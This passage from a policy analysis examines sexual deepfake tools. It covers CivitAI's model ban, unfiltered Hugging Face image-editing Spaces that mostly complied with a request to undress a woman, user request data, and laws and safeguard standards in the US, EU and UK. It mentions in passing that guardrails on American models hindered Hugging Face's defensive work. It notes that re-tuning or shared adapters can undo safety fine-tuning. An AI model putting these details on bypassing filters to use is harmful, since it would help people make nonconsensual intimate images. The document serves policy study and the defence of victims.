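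### CivitAI's ban on models of real people

Long before the ban, CivitAI's cloud provider, OctoML, blocked the site's users from generating explicit images after 404 Media investigated the sexual images people were making there. OctoML then ended its relationship with CivitAI, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML introduce radical new measures to stop abuse*.

In May 2025 CivitAI banned models designed to recreate a real person's likeness. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the ban to new regulations and to pressure from payment processors, one of which had stopped handling the site's payments.

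*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the metadata of downloadable image models on CivitAI and Hugging Face. CivitAI's new ban meant removing all 35,000 deepfake models in that study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*.

Users organised to save the banned models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the other large host. That is about one in seven of the 35,000, though the two counts may not cover the same models. Other copies surely exist on private disks, and people probably saved the most popular models first. Still, most of the banned models don't seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face, so the ban probably removed more models than it moved elsewhere.

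Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but the company enforced it slowly. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the re-uploaded models stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* says the company removed only some of the models that the publication had reported to it in July 2025.

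A year later, Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, which studies online manipulation, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on Hugging Face. If his search was as thorough as 404 Media's, the site had removed nearly all of the 5,000 by then.

### Free image editors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also lets people run models in a browser, through small web apps called Spaces. Visitors need no powerful computer or technical skill. Because the app runs on a server, they can't remove any filters it has.

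In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated how many Spaces have such filters. Both work with AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generation and used a language model to review the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

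Because reading the code could miss safeguards elsewhere, such as inside the model itself, the researchers also tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven complied. The test didn't include video generators, and because it used only one picture and one prompt, it is weak evidence of how reliably each model complies.

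Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people want from such tools. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
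| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 620 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

The last row fits the earlier point that removing celebrities from a model protects few of the people at risk. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other pictures showed real people, so the table doesn't give a rate of non-consensual imagery.

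Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. That claim seems too strong, since someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each version would count separately. A person who only wants to remove a background has less reason to persist, because many other tools do that. Still, several hundred sexual requests in a week is a lot for a new tool that never produced a picture.

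#### Hugging Face's response

WIRED reported that Hugging Face didn't answer its questions about moderation, though some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after the magazine got in touch. The company seems to have replied later. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan, citing WIRED, writes that Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on this. According to the letter, the company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible.

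Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that the company could easily filter a system's inputs and outputs. A universal filter may be difficult, because each Space runs its author's own code and some may send the prompt to another company's server. But that doesn't justify leaving the most popular Spaces unchecked, since Hugging Face could test them and switch off those that fail. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the study's project page, reports that by 5 August the group had built a prototype that automates such testing.

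Responsibility is harder to settle because, as TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out, the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company running the model may all be different parties. Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August who is responsible for what. Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

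### Laws on making and sharing

The main US law, the Take It Down Act, was signed in May 2025. It bans publishing intimate images of an identifiable person, real or AI-generated, without their consent, and makes doing so a federal crime. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process and now have 48 hours to act on a valid request. CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), a guide from a face-recognition company, reports that 48 of the 50 states have their own laws.

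Prosecutors enforce the Act's criminal part, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that ignore removal requests. WIRED reported in July 2026 that US authorities had seized websites hosting sexual deepfakes in the preceding months, but didn't say whether the authorities had used the Act. There seem to be no public figures on how many platforms meet the deadline, so it's too early to judge the removal rule.

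Even with perfect enforcement, the 48-hour period starts only when somebody reports the video, which is little help to a woman whose colleagues share a clip in private messages she never sees. The Act also places few obligations on hosts like CivitAI, because an adapter that can make intimate images is not itself an intimate image.

Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue the people responsible. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn, authorities stepping in*, the Senate passed it in mid-January 2026, during the Grok scandal, but the House still had to approve it. The article notes that this approach, too, is reactive.

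A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce sexually explicit deepfakes and then make them public. It does not cover someone who makes such a video and keeps it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further, making it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. Such a law can in principle apply to a person who makes such a video at home with Wan, but the police would first have to learn that the video exists.

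### Laws on tools

Lawmakers can also ban the tool itself, so that the police can act before there is a victim. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

This offence covers only models "designed" for abuse, such as those the Internet Watch Foundation has described, which offenders train on images of known victims. It doesn't cover Wan, which Alibaba designed for general use, even though an offender may have started from it. The offence therefore applies to people who modify and share models for abuse, but not to the original developer.

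The British government later added a provision that lets authorised organisations test whether a model can produce such material. This removes a legal obstacle to testing safeguards. For open releases, the provision would help most if the testers also re-tuned the model.

"Nudification" apps are harder to define. A face-swap app for joking with friends can use the same software as an app for making sexual deepfakes, and a photo editor's tool for filling in a missing background can also generate a naked body where someone has erased a shirt. A ban on apps that advertise undressing would miss most of the image editors Bouchaud and Semenzin tested, because these were presented as general tools.

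The European Parliament voted to ban AI nudification tools on 16 June 2026, as part of a wider revision of the EU's AI Act, according to Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA : l'Europe interdit les outils de nudification* (2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin summarise the ban as covering AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate content and those without reasonable safeguards against it. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to Euronews' *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026). WIRED reported in July that Britain planned its own ban on "nudify" apps by the end of the year.

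The EU ban could well cover a Hugging Face Space that undresses people on request, because such a Space is a working AI system without reasonable safeguards, whatever its author calls it. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't help the author, because it excludes banned practices. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the argument that the ban won't address the problem because the tools are hosted on Hugging Face and don't need to be apps, but this argument is only partly convincing.

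The ban applies less clearly to a file of weights. The AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which includes the model and what people need to use it, such as an interface. A developer who publishes only weights could argue that it hasn't supplied a system. If courts accept this, the ban will apply to whoever builds an app on the model but not to the developer who released it without safeguards.

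### Laws on developers

Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, allows the state's attorney general to sue a provider or developer of image generation technology that somebody used to make a deepfake. The attorney general must show that the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place" (quoted in Kamachee et al.).

Neither Arkansas nor the EU has settled what counts as reasonable. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the Lawfare podcast that the question of what makes a safeguard sufficient needs a lot of attention. For an open video generator, the answer could depend on when the court tests the safeguard:

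- If it tests the complete package on the day of release, a default filter might be enough, although anyone can delete it.
- If it tests the weights without the filter, the developer would need to filter the training data or remove nudity from the model.
- If it tests the model after ordinary re-tuning, no developer has published evidence that its open video generator would pass.

The second standard seems the most defensible for now. Removing nudity from HunyuanVideo takes about two hours on an old processor, so a large company would struggle to argue that this is too expensive. The third would measure protection better, but it would require developers to solve an open research problem.

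The EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a text-to-video generator counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

| Duty | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
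|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Doesn't apply | Applies |

The last row matters most for safety fine-tuning but probably applies to few open video generators. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per parameter for each patch of video, plus a similar amount for attention in long clips. A model the size of Wan's 14-billion-parameter version would reach the threshold after training on about two to four billion five-second clips. Nvidia used about 348 million clips for Cosmos 3, though a developer can train on each clip several times.

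This threshold is a poor guide to the risk of sexual deepfakes. A model needs far less computing power to make a convincing nude deepfake of someone than to pose the large-scale dangers that the systemic-risk rules mainly address. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but until it does, most developers of open video generators have no duty under these rules to test for abuse.

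The exemption also depends on the licence, which must let people use, modify and share the model freely. MiniMax's licence for H3 probably wouldn't qualify, because people in the EU need separate permission.

### Labelling

The AI Act's labelling rules apply more widely. Companies that supply generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as synthetic, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, wherever the supplier is based, according to JSS's *AI Act* (2026), an interview with a Paris lawyer. Loupia (2026) reports in *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* that suppliers of generators already in service before the summer had until 2 December to add an invisible mark.

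Open-source systems aren't exempt from these rules. But users of an open model can remove the mark, so the law will probably have the most effect on commercial services and on people who keep the default settings.

Redmiles raises the more basic objection that whether a video is fake is a different question from whether it is "of me". She says existing systems for reporting and attesting content don't solve the second problem or prevent anyone from making the content. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself already knows it's fake. A label may stop some viewers from believing the video, but it humiliates her even if they know it's fake. Labels are more useful against disinformation, which does harm mainly by deceiving people.

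### Does one unsafe model make restraint pointless?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which developers and hosts could use as an excuse for doing little. The argument is that Wan is already on thousands of private disks, so anyone who wants to make sexual videos can use it, whatever the next company does.

The argument has some force where unsafe tools are common and easy to reach. In the AI Forensics test, two of nine image editors didn't comply with the request. Someone who tried two of the nine at random would have a 1 in 36 chance of failing with both (2/9 × 1/8). When most tools comply, one careful developer makes almost no difference, but a host can make a much larger one because it can act on all nine at once.

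They reply, as they do when defending default filters, that small obstacles deter casual and teenage offenders. They add that these obstacles can keep abusive apps from seeming normal. Lawmakers also have a clearer act to punish when someone has to disable a safeguard deliberately.

#### How good is the comparison with piracy?

Kamachee and colleagues cite an 11–14% rise in legal sales when search engines remove links to pirated copies, a figure from a 2023 piece by Smith for the Hudson Institute. They also cite Danaher and colleagues, who found in 2017 that people shift towards legal sources when search engines merely rank pirate sites lower.

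The comparison with piracy works well in one respect, because there too a determined minority supplies everybody else, much as one person can train a sexual adapter that thousands download. Even so, making pirated copies harder to find changed what ordinary users did.

The analogy with film piracy is weaker for model weights than for Spaces and apps. People who pirate films have to find each one, so any obstacle to finding films affects them each time. Spaces and apps are similar because people return to them for each picture, but someone who has downloaded a video model can keep using it without visiting the host again.

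Pirates can also easily buy the film instead, whereas nobody can lawfully buy a sexual video of a classmate who hasn't agreed to one. Some would-be offenders might lose interest or watch ordinary pornography instead, but the piracy figures can't show how many.

The 11–14% is also a change in sales, not piracy. Suppose people buy 100 copies of a film and pirate 300. A 12% rise in sales is 12 copies, so if each replaced a pirated copy, piracy would fall by only 4%. If people had pirated 50 copies, piracy would fall by 24%. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate what share of deepfake abuse a host could prevent.

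The piracy studies support the claim that friction can change behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate its effect on deepfakes. The hosts' record is more direct evidence. Most of the models CivitAI banned don't seem to have moved to Hugging Face. An unknown browser tool also received hundreds of sexual requests in a week, which suggests that plenty of people prefer something free and easy to use over running a model at home. These people are the most likely to give up if the easy tools disappear.

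A study could provide better evidence by counting sexual deepfakes before and after a host's ban and comparing the change with that in a similar period when no host changed its rules. No such study seems to exist.

The argument that safety fine-tuning comes too late, because unsafe models are already public, is also weaker for future models. Wan ranks far below the newest open generators, so if a developer removes a much better model's ability to generate nudity, abusers must either accept Wan's lower quality or work to restore that ability. Hosts can make safety fine-tuning more useful by refusing to carry adapters that undo it.

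### The case for open weights

None of this shows that developers should stop publishing weights. Kamachee and colleagues say they don't consider open models harmful on balance, and they argue for safeguards rather than a ban.

Research is one of the main benefits of open weights. Almost everything known about how well concept removal works in video comes from models such as CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan, because outsiders could change their weights and examine the results. A company that keeps its model closed can report a low nudity rate, but nobody else can check what the weights still contain.

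Open weights also give users privacy, which protects abusers as well as legitimate users. A hospital can run the model on its own computers to turn patients' scans into training videos, without sending the scans to another company. A film studio can keep unreleased footage on its own computers in the same way.

Competition is another reason to allow open weights. If only a few companies controlled the best generators, they could decide what everyone else may make and at what price. Pika and fal.ai were able to build faster versions of H3 within months because MiniMax had published it. Open weights also let users avoid restrictions that block legitimate work. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself against an autonomous cyberattack after the guardrails on American models hindered its work. That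 was not a video model, but a documentary maker reconstructing a war crime could face similar refusals.

Most of these benefits would remain if developers removed nudity before release. A studio could still adapt the model, a hospital could keep its data private, and competitors could build on the model. Researchers would lose little if developers gave vetted groups the original weights.

Restrictions conflict mainly with lawful adult use. Bouchaud and Semenzin take no position against pornography and accept that people can make AI-generated sexual content legitimately and with consent. Kamachee and colleagues agree, provided developers collect the training data with consent and work to prevent abuse. For instance, adult performers might want to make videos from their own likenesses, and sex educators need to show bodies. Payment processors are poorly suited to judging such cases because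 they can cut off a whole site without having to weigh one use against another.

Safety fine-tuning would make this work harder but not impossible. An adult studio could re-tune the model on footage of consenting performers, just as abusers can re-tune it to undo the safeguard. A few hours of training is little trouble for a professional. A fifteen-year-old with a classmate's photograph is less likely to make the effort, but wouldn't need to if somebody had already shared a finished adapter.
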